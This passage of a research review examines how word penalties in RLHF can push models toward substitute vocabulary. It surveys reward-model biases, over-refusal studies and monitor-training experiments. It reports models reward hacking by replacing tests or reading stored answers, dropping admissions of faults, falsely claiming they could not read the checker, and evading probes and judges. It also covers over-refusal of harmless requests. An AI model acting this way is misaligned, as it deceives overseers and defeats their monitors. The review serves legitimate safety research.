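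With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, so silence reliably earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came at the start of the conversation, because after a few silent turns the reference policy also assigned a higher probability to silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts in pairs, it rated the untrained model better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

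That experiment didn't penalise any words, so it doesn't test topic avoidance. It does show that a KL limit that sounds tight can still allow a drastic change if the new behaviour is simple. Always using a word that the reference policy chose once in 10,000 answers adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence per answer, so such a limit can also allow a coined word, though finding one in training is difficult.

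### What training can actually find

The formula covers all possible answers, whereas a training run learns only from the answers it samples. Suppose a run scores 256 answers per step, 16 for each of 16 prompts. If every prompt calls for the warning, a form with probability 0.0001 appears about once in 39 steps. If only one prompt in a hundred does, the form appears about once in 3,900 steps. Until it appears, it receives no score, so training cannot reinforce it.

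If the reference policy gave a form a probability of exactly zero, even perfect optimisation would leave it at zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves this for successful answers in general. Language models almost never assign an exact zero, but *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes answers this improbable as effectively invisible under finite sampling.

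Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many times a behaviour must appear for reinforcement learning to strengthen it. They trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest. Occasionally the lock has changed, and the player should switch to a hammer after a couple of failures. The researchers edited the games to control how often a model had seen a player make this switch, then ran reinforcement learning on groups of attempts at the same puzzle.

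Nine of ten runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one in 23 relevant decisions in the games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one in 232 or less often. In those 90 runs, training made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. The best predictor of learning was the number of groups expected to include at least one winning switch. The chance of learning was 50% with about 35 such groups and 90% with about 80. With four or eight times as much training at the one-in-232 rate, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch.

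In the paracetamol case, an unpenalised synonym would correspond to the key. It works nearly every time, so training keeps reinforcing it while the coined word gets rarer. If the figure of 35 carried over, a word with probability 0.0001 would need nearly 1,400 steps of 256 answers to have an even chance of taking off. It may well not carry over, because the largest of these models had 85 million parameters and the researchers tie the number to their puzzles and training recipe. The more general finding, that a rare option needs repeated successes before it can take off, held across thirteen versions of the recipe.

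Even after a model samples a rare form, training may strengthen it slowly. According to *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a standard update rule changes low-probability words much less than likely ones. Penalties also favour likely words. Zhu and colleagues calculated that when an update penalises a word the policy has just written, it raises the raw scores of the other candidates in proportion to their current probabilities, so the likeliest candidate gets the largest increase. The optimum would instead raise the scores of all the unpenalised candidates equally.

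RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) likewise prove in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* that most of the freed probability goes to options that were already dominant. In more extreme cases, it can concentrate on the single most likely output while nearly all others become less likely, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the squeezing effect. Real training could therefore easily put more than 64% on the synonym in the worked example and less than 32% on the roundabout phrase.

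With no KL penalty, every mix of the unpenalised wordings earns the same reward, so the formula doesn't determine which of them the model will use. That depends on the path of the updates. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself drives policies towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this. A run without a KL penalty would probably settle on one stock substitute, most likely one that was already common when training began.

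### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers call this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital. Suppose a system settles on an action X, and its designers add a penalty that covers X. Whatever made X attractive is still there, so the system may next choose the most similar action that the penalty doesn't cover.

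His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers penalise that. It then plans to use cocaine, and once they have penalised the known drugs, it plans to research a new one. Later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin. Each patch seems to work until the system becomes capable enough to consider more options.

The argument has three preconditions. First, the system must search for whatever serves its goal, though it needn't plan ahead. Second, the domain must be too rich to list every close alternative to a forbidden action. (In noughts and crosses, a designer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose.) Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value, unlike the makers of a chess program, who can define checkmate.

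A policy under a word penalty meets all three conditions. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and reward, English has no complete list of ways to say "overdose", and a reward model only estimates what people want. The formula also defines "nearest" more precisely than Yudkowsky does. Among equally rewarded options, the nearest is the one the reference policy was most likely to produce. That is often a synonym, but it can also be an omission that is probable under the reference policy even though it changes the meaning a lot.

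Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, mostly agreed in the comments, but doubted that anyone would seriously build a system to maximise an objective minus a few ad hoc penalties, because the approach looked so clearly bound to fail. He may be right about an advanced AI's overall goal, but researchers already train models against lists of forbidden strings to control smaller matters such as wording.

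Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, suggested that a system might learn from the patches. He imagined a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. After a few rounds, a robot that could generalise would infer that it shouldn't break vases at all. Armstrong hoped that enough examples might teach much broader restrictions, but he left open whether a system could learn these without also learning to manipulate the people who write the examples.

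Generalising helps only if the reward model's training examples identify the real fault. If the fault is recklessness, but the reward model has learned to penalise "overdose", "toxic dose" and "more than your liver can cope with", it will most naturally generalise to penalising any mention of overdoses. The policy can then no longer avoid the penalty by using synonyms, but it is also penalised for a correct warning, however worded, so its best remaining option is to omit the warning. The reward model can learn to penalise recklessness instead only if its training examples include careful answers that contain the word "overdose" and are rated highly.

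### How a policy's position differs from a user's

A creator can think of "unalive" once and decide to use it, whereas a policy has to produce a new wording by chance and get a better score for it, usually many times. Creators also face no KL penalty for using a rare word. For a policy, that penalty favours coinages that are already popular, because a model trained on social media posts will give "unalive" a far higher probability than a word nobody has ever used.

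A creator also writes for viewers, who are separate from the filter. In training, by contrast, one reward model often both penalises a word and rewards a useful warning. A substitute must then be unlike the penalised word but clear enough for the same model to reward it. "Toxic dose" might meet both conditions, but a code word such as "accountant" would make the warning nonsense and lose the reward. Coded wording is more likely where a crude word list applies the penalty and a separate, more capable model grades helpfulness.

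Creators gain attention, income or company when viewers understand them, but clarity benefits a policy only as far as it raises the score. If the reward model scores a vague hint as highly as a plain warning, nothing in training keeps the substitute understandable to a patient. Written reasoning can even be unintelligible to everyone except the policy, as long as it helps the policy reach a well-rewarded final answer.

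New words spread among people by imitation, but within a policy they can spread because all prompts share the same weights, so an update on one prompt can change the wording on others. In one of the puzzle runs by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, a model never tried the hammer on one type of obstacle during training, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of switching tools after a failure. A policy might similarly learn to soften its language in general, including words that were never penalised. Wording learned in one training run doesn't spread to another, however, unless one model's output ends up in the other's training data.

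### Conditions for evasive vocabulary

The formula and the limits of training together imply four conditions, and evasive vocabulary needs all of them.

1. The content earns reward elsewhere, enough to make a substitute worth more than silence.
2. The penalty follows the form of the words. If the reward model marked down the meaning equally in every wording, all the wordings would shrink by the same factor and none would gain on the others.
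3. Another form is within reach. The policy must produce it often enough for training to score and reinforce it, and the penalty must be large enough, relative to β, to overcome the form's lower starting probability.
4. Something can still use the meaning, whether a human reader, a grader or the policy's own later reasoning. Otherwise the new wording no longer does the old word's job, and the policy has in effect dropped the topic.

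Training experiments can vary these conditions one at a time, for instance by penalising a word in a task that doesn't need it. The penalty must also be strong enough to produce a visible effect. With *d* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the optimal policy would still use "overdose" 66% of the time, down from 70%, even if all four conditions held.

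## Which words and topics reward models mark up or down

Researchers audit a reward model on a fixed set of answers, called the audit distribution. These audits have found that certain words, including names for groups of people, strongly affect the model's scores. But the most striking results come from one-word answers that a chatbot would hardly ever give.

### Every token as an answer

The low scores for references to Jews and Black people come from an audit by Christian and colleagues of ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, in January 2025. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, so they didn't have to guess in advance which words would matter. A token is the unit of text a model reads, often a word or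 part of one. The models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 family have about 128,000.

Even two reward models from the same developer scored words differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs, profanity and words for violence. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with "opportunity" and "discovery" close to the top, and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of program code.

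The researchers also had the reward models rank more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order (a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of 0.55), compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with the site's visitors on only about 65% of pairs. A word or substitute that one reward model penalises may therefore be safe with another.

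Both of the developer's models gave very low scores to nouns for minority groups. The Llama-based one scored "homosexuals" below every other token except one piece of code. Nearly every token is a poor answer to the question, so the model's average score is roughly that of an irrelevant answer, and "homosexuals" scored about 2.8 standard deviations below it. In the Gemma-based model, "pathologist" scored almost as badly as "killers", probably because of its associations with death and disease.

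If a reward model simply treated a group as bad, the group's name should score well as an answer to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" The researchers searched for the lowest-scoring short answers to both questions, again with the Gemma-based model. "Jews" appeared in both sets of results, each time next to a fragment of code. This is the best evidence in the audit for a topic-sensitive reward model, because the mention lowered the score on both the positive and the negative question, but it comes from a few searches on one model.

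The comparison with the website supports the same conclusion. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but it was 6,591st in the models' average ranking. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for visitors and 5,913th for the models. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and someone who ranks sex highly may still not want a chatbot to bring it up.

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models mark down group names because these names appear mostly in rejected answers in harmlessness data. Hate-speech classifiers have wrongly flagged words such as "Muslim" and "mosque" for the same reason. The explanation is plausible but untested for these reward models, because developers document their training data too poorly for outsiders to trace a score back to it.

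Reward models inherit some word preferences from the pretrained models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, built reward models from Llama and Gemma using identical comparisons and settings. The Llama versions still ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The original pretrained models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. More preference data narrowed the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to overcome most of it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. The study didn't test whether reward models also inherit penalties on group names.

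### Common words and coined ones

A coined word has to escape the penalty and also score well. Christian and colleagues found in their first audit that more frequent English words tended to score higher. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for the question about the "best" thing, in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

Positive words are more common than negative ones in English, which explains part of the reward models' preference for common words. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the preference remained significant in some models, but how many depended heavily on the question: two for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

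It also has a conspicuous exception in "sonder", which John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The word scored 4.22 in the Gemma-based model, close to 4.56 for "LOVE". A rare word can evidently score well if the reward model has learned a pleasant meaning for it. But "sonder" was established enough to have its own token. A new coinage such as "overd0se" normally takes several tokens, so the single-token audit provides little evidence of how it would score.

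Research on longer texts suggests a similar preference for the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence that annotators favour answers that a base model finds more likely, even when the answers are equally correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges show the same tendency, and that post-training barely strengthens it.

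For a coinage, this familiarity bonus would add to the effect of the KL penalty. Suppose the annotators' preference in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) carries over to a reward model, which adds *a* · ln π_ref(y|x) to the rest of the reward, *r*. The optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + *a*/β) · exp(*r*(x, y)/β)

In the earlier example, the coined word started out 2,000 times rarer than "toxic dose". Equal rewards would have kept that ratio. With *a* = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.2 and the coined word ends up about 9,100 times rarer. The value of *a* is invented, but any positive value favours the ordinary synonym.

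### Biases that persist in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on complete answers. Four were recent, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa. The researchers looked for biases of form and attitude, not for penalised topics.

| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
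| Length | Pair a wrong maths answer with a correct one of about 170 or 480 words | The older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them |
| Hedging | Put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Position | Move the correct answer among options A to D | Results varied by 2 to 28% across positions |
| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the model otherwise gets right | The models sided with the user 24 to 63% of the time |
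| Model style | Compare rewards with how typical an answer is of a particular language model | Correlations averaged about 0.1 in size |

The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, but this correction went too far in some models, which chose short wrong answers over long right ones.

The closest example of a penalised phrase is a hedge. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, so they penalised doubt even where it was justified. The test used only one stock phrase, so it is hard to tell whether the models penalise those words or any expression of doubt. If they penalise any expression of doubt, a policy would earn more reward by sounding certain than by finding a new way to say "I'm not sure".

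To measure style, the researchers calculated how much more probable each of 4,800 chatbot answers was under one of ten language models than under the others. They then compared this with the answer's reward. For some language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative. The researchers estimate that this accounts for 4 to 16% of the variation in reward rankings.

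A policy could therefore pick up another model's characteristic words from a reward that doesn't penalise any topic. To show that a topic penalty caused a change in vocabulary, an experiment needs a control run that uses the same reward model with only that penalty removed. A run with no reward model would remove the style bias along with the penalty.

Reward models may also misjudge the substitutes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and model judges disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. A roundabout phrase is usually vaguer than the word it replaces, and a technical synonym is closer to jargon, so readers and the reward model may well disagree about which substitute is better.

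### Why a low score may not change the policy

Fein and colleagues didn't examine what policies learn during RLHF, and Christian and colleagues say they don't know how the biases they found interact with the KL penalty.

The token audit tested each word as an entire answer. "Pathologist" scored about four points below the average token on the Gemma-based model, but nobody has shown how much of that gap would remain if the word appeared in a good 300-word answer about a biopsy. The rest of the answer might make the meaning clear enough to remove the penalty.

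Some biases also cancel out during training. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, on full answers. When the researchers changed the race or gender of the person in the prompt and kept the answer identical, the model gave systematically higher rewards if the person was white or male. But a bonus that every answer to a prompt receives does not affect an update that compares those answers with one another. The model also gave higher rewards to answers tailored to the version of the prompt it was scoring, and this bias does affect the comparison.

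The most useful audit for evasive vocabulary would take good answers that need a sensitive word, replace that word with a synonym, and compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. None of these studies did this for words like "overdose".

### How a slight preference can change a vocabulary

The evidence that word preferences reach a policy is better for favoured words than for penalised ones. In 2024, people noticed that "delve" and "intricate" had become more common in scientific abstracts, apparently because researchers were using ChatGPT to write them. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 such words and suspected that human feedback was the cause, but their experiment with raters was inconclusive.

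Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 to two versions of Llama 3.2, Base and Instruct, and had each version continue them. Only Instruct had been trained on human preferences. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real second halves.

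Instruct also had other training, including instruction tuning and safety work, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback. The researchers therefore tested whether people prefer these words. They had Llama write many versions of each abstract from the same keywords, then chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. They left out "delve" and other well-known examples. The raters came mainly from African countries, because AI companies often recruit feedback workers in the Global South.

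In the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers excluded careless participants, raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This preference is slight, but optimisation can magnify it. The gap between two reward model scores usually represents the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. A model that matched these raters would score the favoured version higher by ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. That gap would multiply the odds of the favoured version by only 1.2 with β = 0.5, but by about 120 with β = 0.02.

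The same arithmetic applies when raters dislike a word. If they rejected answers containing "overdose" 52.4% of the time, they would probably never notice their bias, but a policy trained with a weak KL penalty could almost stop using the word.

However, the experiment doesn't explain every overused word. Raters chose the version with the favoured vocabulary only 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", the word with the largest rise, and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suggest that "nuanced" may have become conspicuous, as "delve" had. The versions may also have differed in sentence structure or other features that raters liked.

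### Refusals that harmless words trigger

If safety rewards penalise words as well as harm, the resulting models should sometimes refuse harmless requests because of their wording. Zhang and colleagues found such refusals in their synonym test. They also measured how strongly individual words push a model towards refusing, by adding each of 71,583 words to the end of 48 harmless prompts and recording the change in the internal activity of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The words with the strongest effects were sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime, which resemble the lowest-scoring words in the Gemma-based reward model.

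A second scan used prompts that the model almost always answered. Adding the ten strongest words from that scan to 20 new prompts of the same kind raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding neutral words did. But in nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. A recipe request that ends with a word for sexual violence is no longer clearly harmless, so the synonym test is a fairer measure of oversensitivity.

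The eight models in the study shared some of these reactions. Sixty words ranked in the top 1% for every model, although the full rankings agreed only moderately. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether safety training had produced the reactions.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of safety training in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, though they used example refusals instead of a reward model. They took a version of Llama 3 without safeguards and trained it to refuse harmful requests. They then rewrote those requests to be harmless and tested the model on them. For example, a question about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before training and 71% afterwards, even though the training had included harmless requests with helpful answers.

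Rewording the harmless requests to have less in common with the originals reduced refusals to 45%. So wording mattered, but much of the rise in refusals had a broader cause. In a related comparison, a model trained with general-purpose harmless examples refused 96% of school maths problems, which can hardly be due to dangerous words.

Refusal rates for current commercial models vary by subject and can vary by language. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. In cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused none of the medical questions in English and 2% of those in Zulu.

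Biology is the clearest exception to the low rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models five times on each of 12 harmless prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 92% of these trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42%. Mistral Large 3 refused in only one of 180 trials across the whole benchmark, which also includes less benign prompts. With so few biology prompts, the exact rates could easily change. A developer may also restrict biology deliberately because mistakes there could do so much harm. Replacing single words in the 12 prompts would help show whether the models were reacting to the vocabulary or to the subject.

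## Training experiments with penalised words and content

Few researchers have trained a policy with a penalty on a single word. Most penalise a behaviour, usually cheating on a programming task, and use a monitor to detect it.

### A penalty on the output that changed the reasoning

The rigged-puzzle experiments described earlier come from a study of "feedback spillover", the effect where a penalty on a model's output also changes its written reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on two kinds of puzzle. The reward combined a score for solving the puzzle with a penalty on the final output.

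In one puzzle, the model read which objects had set off a detector and had to work out whether a new object would. It answered with a short explanation, and the researchers penalised the word "detector" there. Across many runs, the word also became rarer in the model's reasoning and sometimes disappeared from it.

The other puzzle was to find the size of the largest island in a grid of ones and zeros. The researchers had added a random number to the stored solution, so a correct count always failed. The model could pass only by reading the stored value or by tampering with the program that checked its answer. When training penalised the phrase "ground truth", the program's label for the stored value, the model typically called it the "answer" instead and passed as often as before.

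In this experiment, the policy switched to an ordinary synonym, which hid very little. One sample of its reasoning mentions which answer the checking program expects, so a reader can still tell that the policy has read the stored value.

The researchers then replaced the string search with a judging model, GPT-4.1-mini, which penalised any mention of reading the checking program. The judge received only the model's short explanation of each command, not the command or the reasoning. The model came to mention reading the program less often in both its output and its reasoning, but it kept reading it. Early in training, it discussed the program's code in its reasoning. Later, it started counting the island from scratch there and never mentioned the code. In most attempts, the model read the program and claimed in the output of the same turn that it couldn't. It made no such claims in runs without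 the penalty.

The pass rate was 82.6% with the judge's penalty and 93.8% without it. Short training may explain part of the gap, because one run with four times as many attempts reached 87%. By the end of that run, the model's reasoning hardly mentioned the program.

The researchers suggest two causes. The same weights produce the reasoning and the output, so an update that makes a word rarer in one can make it rarer in the other. The model also reads its own reasoning as it writes the output, so when the reasoning avoids a subject, the output is more likely to avoid it too, and training reinforces both. Using one model for the reasoning and another for the output removes only the first cause. This separation sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot from run to run.

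These results have three limitations. A model this small may barely distinguish its reasoning from its answer, and a larger one might show less spillover. Penalising a single word may also just make that word less likely everywhere, though the judge runs partly address this concern because the judge penalised a subject rather than a phrase. Finally, the model could look up the value without writing about it, so it lost nothing by leaving the subject out and didn't have to encode it.

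### Predicting when reasoning stops being informative

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on tasks it could solve only by writing out its steps, and penalised it for using listed strings in those steps. As the list grew, the model switched to substitutes that weren't on it (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*).

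In 2026, four alignment researchers proposed a framework for predicting which penalties make reasoning uninformative. They split the reward into one part for the final output and one for the text of the reasoning, then asked whether the same reasoning could earn both and still describe what the model is doing.

| Relation between the two rewards | What defines it | Example of a reward for the reasoning |
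|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well can't describe the reasoning that the output needs | A penalty for mentioning a cheat, where cheating passes the tests |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes that reasoning accurately | A bonus for writing in capital letters |
| Aligned | Text that scores well requires reasoning that improves the output | A bonus for logically sound steps |

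The framework predicts that reasoning becomes uninformative only when the rewards conflict. The researchers tested this on two tasks, in which the model either planted a hidden flaw in a program or tracked a coin through a series of flips. They paired each task with several rewards for the reasoning and checked whether a monitor could still tell what the model was reasoning about. The monitor could still do this under the orthogonal and aligned rewards, but much less well under the conflicting ones, which in the coin task included a length penalty.

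The conflicting rewards were also harder to optimise. The researchers think this explains why some earlier experiments that put pressure on a model's reasoning found no concealment. The OpenAI agents that hid their intent and kept cheating also fit the framework, since they faced heavy pressure from conflicting rewards. Such concealment may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training raised one such policy's rate of genuine solutions from 11.2% to 48.6%.

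Under the framework, a penalty on "overdose" in the reasoning of the paracetamol example is orthogonal, because the model can avoid it by writing "toxic dose", which means the same thing. If the designer penalised every wording of the idea, the rewards would conflict whenever the answer depended on that idea.

However, the framework doesn't predict feedback spillover. In the puzzle experiments, no reward applied to the reasoning, so the output reward had nothing to conflict with, but the reasoning still became less informative. The framework also assumes that a model's reasoning is transparent before training starts.

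### Cheating under probes and judges

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) has the most thorough comparison of monitors. They also used Qwen3-4B, but had it answer without a chain of thought, so the penalties applied to everything it wrote. They built three tasks, each with a loophole.

| Task | What earned reward | How the model exploited it |
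|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | Passing the tests | It replaced the tests with its own |
| Medical questions | Matching a physician's answer, with half credit for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient | It endorsed the patient's mistaken diagnosis |
| Short biographies | Accuracy, quality and the number of facts, which counted double | It invented facts |

No prompt encouraged the model to cheat. The researchers repeated each condition ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. Each run lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies, with 256 answers per step.

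Two kinds of monitor supplied the penalties. One was a probe of the model's internal activity, trained on data from other tasks. The other was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model acting as a judge. Its instructions described the task and reward hacking in general, but not the loophole. In the programming task, a flagged answer lost 3 points, the same number that a correct solution earned.

Most of the programming runs still ended in cheating under either monitor. Against the probe, this happened in two stages. The model first moved towards cheating answers that the probe had been bad at recognising from the start. Wong and colleagues call this "semantic evasion", though the term doesn't necessarily imply new words. They measured it by feeding the answers to the original model and running the probe on that model's activations. If the probe's score falls on this test, the text itself has changed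 in a way the probe misses.

The model's internal activity also changed, but only after cheating had become the dominant behaviour. The probe's score for the same answer was then lower on the trained model's activity than on the original model's. The shift was largest at the layer the probe monitored, with some at a nearby layer. A search of the model's vocabulary would not reveal this second stage, because both measurements use the same text.

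### Explanations added and admissions dropped

When models were trained against the judge, the text of their cheating answers changed in several ways. Wong and colleagues used language models to list features of the answers and count them. The last column of the table below covers all the answers in runs where the loophole was closed.

| Feature | Cheating answers, no monitor | Cheating answers, judge's penalty | Runs without the loophole |
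|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5.4% | 29.0% | 15.8% |
| Printed test results with labels | 4.8% | 20.5% | 0.0% |
| Introduction before the code | 19.6% | 36.6% | 49.1% |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken, unfinished or inefficient | 41.7% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Closing paragraph of doubts about the code | 12.1% | 3.0% | 5.5% |

The added explanations and labelled test results made the cheating look like ordinary work. The judge missed cheating slightly more often in answers with these features, even though it was instructed not to trust a model's explanations of its own code. The correlations were tiny, at about −0.03.

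The fall in admissions may matter more, though the paper gives it less attention. The judge was noticeably better at catching cheating answers that admitted a fault (a correlation of 0.17), and the share of cheating answers that did so fell from more than 40% to about 6%. The policy kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning its faults, much as Qwen3-4B had in the puzzle with the altered solution.

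Some changes didn't help the policy evade the judge. Introductions became nearly twice as common, but the judge was better at catching answers that had one. The same was true of long comments explaining the code's strategy. Training against a monitor evidently causes some lexical drift that doesn't help evasion, so even a comparison with unmonitored runs can't prove that a particular change spread because it avoided the penalty. The significance levels are only approximate because the researchers tested the features one at a time and answers from the same run aren't independent.

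### Why random errors are harder to exploit

The judge had looked adequate before training, when it was right on 86% of a fixed set of programming answers. The probe was right on 76% of a similar set. To test how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that had access to the true label of every answer but returned the wrong one at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases.

The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. Their errors were random, so the policy couldn't learn to avoid detection by writing its cheating answers differently. A real monitor repeatedly misses the same kinds of cheating answer. Those answers get higher rewards, so training makes them more common, and the monitor's accuracy on the policy's current answers (the policy-induced distribution) falls below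 its accuracy on the fixed set.

Whether honest attempts earn more reward than cheating depends on the monitor's accuracy. A successful cheat earned 3.5 points, 3 for passing and 0.5 for code that ran. A monitor with 90% accuracy deducts 3 points from nine in ten cheats, which leaves an average of 0.8. By the time cheating usually broke out, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt was worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points on average, or 1.25 after subtracting 0.3 for false alarms. With a 70% monitor, cheating averages 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65. Random errors therefore keep a poor monitor from getting worse but don't make it adequate.

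Real judges did become less accurate. Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs against it. Three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34% on the same answers, so the policy had found weaknesses that the judges shared. A judge's score on a fixed test was a poor predictor of how well it would work in training. GLM 5.1 scored 85%, almost the same as Qwen3 235B, but policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B.

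### A penalty based on word statistics

Of these programming experiments, the one by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *HACKTRACE* comes closest to using a word penalty. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems in up to three attempts, with feedback from visible tests that the model couldn't edit. The model could cheat by storing the expected outputs or treating the visible inputs as special cases. They told it in the prompt that printing the expected outputs counted as success. Under a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of attempts used a shortcut, so the experiment tests how to restrain a policy that cheats readily and doesn't measure how often a policy would cheat.

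A solution earned 1 point for passing the visible tests and lost up to 10, depending on a detector's score. One detector weighted each word in the files by how often it appeared there and how rare it was elsewhere, then used these weights to estimate the probability that the solution used a shortcut. This could work well at first because 93% of the cheating solutions in the researchers' main collection named the shortcut in a comment.

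After 120 steps, the penalty seemed to have worked. On new problems, 4.7% of passing solutions cheated, compared with about 85% in runs without a penalty. The researchers then continued eight of the runs to step 240. During those additional steps, 46% of passing solutions in training cheated, and the detector scored 339 of the 344 cheats below 0.5. By then, most cheating solutions had no comments.

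The researchers score a detector by how often it ranks a cheating solution above an honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The word-based detector's score fell from 0.96 to 0.14, which means it usually ranked the honest solution above the cheating one. But most of the cheats came from a few runs. On new problems, the average rate of cheating was 19.8%, with an interval from 0.5% to 47.6%, so we can't tell from this experiment how reliably a policy learns to drop the comments.

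A detector that used 22 features of the code remained effective for all 240 steps. Some of the features recorded whether the visible test inputs and outputs appeared in the program as fixed values. Deleting a comment doesn't remove a copied output from the program, so this detector measured something much closer to the conduct the researchers wanted to stop. Across eight runs with this penalty, the cheating rate among passing solutions on new problems averaged 1.2% between steps 140 and 240. A version with only seven of the features did less well, with a cheating rate of 10.5% over the first 120 steps, though the interval was again wide.

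HACKTRACE itself is a probe that reads the model's internal activity as it writes the code. It also held up, with a cheating rate of 0.5% over the same steps. Jiang and colleagues trained the probe on the same kind of shortcut that the policy was taking, which may explain the apparent conflict with Wong and colleagues' results. When Wong and colleagues did the same, their probe also suppressed cheating. The model's internal activity still shifted away from the probe in runs that hadn't supplied the probe's training data, which suggests that some pressure to evade it remained.

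### Weak penalties and excessive ones

A weak penalty gives a policy little incentive to hide anything. In the HACKTRACE experiments, Jiang and colleagues varied the penalty's weight in runs that included problems with faulty tests, which only a shortcut could pass. Without a penalty, 82% of passing solutions involved cheating. The figure was 81% with a weight of 0.5, 30% with a weight of 1, and 3% with a weight of 10.

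The weakest penalty failed because cheating still earned more reward than failing honestly, even though the detector recognised the cheating easily. At a weight of 0.5, a cheat that passed scored about 0.56 points after the detector's penalty, while an honest failure scored about −0.08.

Wong and colleagues similarly found that when a monitor had more influence, fewer runs cheated (a correlation of −0.65), but the model's internal activity shifted further away from the probe (a weaker correlation of −0.24). They measured influence by dividing the average penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. When the penalty was light or the monitor flagged few answers, the policy learned to cheat without first learning to evade the monitor.

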